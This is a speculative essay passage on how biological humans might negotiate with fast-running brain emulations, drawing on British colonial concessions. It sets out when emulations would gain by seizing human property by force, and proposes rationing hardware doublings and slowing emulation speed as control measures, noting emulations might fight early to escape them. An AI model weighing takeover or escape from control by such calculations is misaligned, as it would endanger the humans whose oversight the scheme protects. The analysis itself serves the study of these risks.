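The Dominions took 92 years to go from the Durham Report to the Statute of Westminster. Emulations running 1,000 times faster than humans would live through that much time in 34 days. If a human government made concessions at Britain's pace, the emulations would have changed completely between one concession and the next.

An agreement could still last if emulations had little to gain by breaking it. Suppose biological humans own property worth 100 and the emulation economy is worth 500. If emulations were sure of winning, they would gain by seizing the property unless the fight destroyed more than a fifth of their economy. If their economy then doubled five times, to 16,000, while human property stayed at 100, they would lose more than they gained even if the fight destroyed only 1 percent of their economy. But if biological humans had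 reinvested everything and their property had grown just as fast, emulations would still gain unless the fight destroyed more than a fifth of their economy.

Biological humans might be safer with a modest, fixed claim than with a constant share of a booming economy. This would work only if emulations could still be harmed for seizing that claim, either by biological humans or by the disorder that followed. Land and power sites would also become more expensive as the economy grew, so biological humans who owned only those might become a more tempting target even if they never asked for more.

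Whether to concede early or late depends on the concession. Laurens's letter is some evidence that Britain should have stopped taxing the colonies sooner, though he had a motive to blame Britain for the war. Biological humans would also get the best terms at the start, while emulations were few and ran on human-owned hardware. But that is when humans would know least about how emulations behave, and they might give away something they couldn't get back. Control of chip factories and power stations looks like a bad early concession, but self-government within an emulation city looks like a good one, since it would meet a grievance without adding much to emulations' power to fight.

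Delay would help biological humans only if the number of emulations stopped growing in the meantime. A government could release enough new hardware for one doubling at a time and settle the terms of each doubling before allowing the next. Going from a million emulations to eight billion takes 13 doublings. If each agreement took six months, emulations would match humans in number after six and a half years, instead of 13 months at one doubling a month.

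Emulations would have to run near human speed during those years, because at a speed-up of 1,000 each six-month negotiation would feel like 500 years. They might also fight early to escape the limit. A fixed timetable would give them a reason to wait if they believed biological humans would release the hardware as promised. A government could make that promise more credible by handing over the first few batches early.
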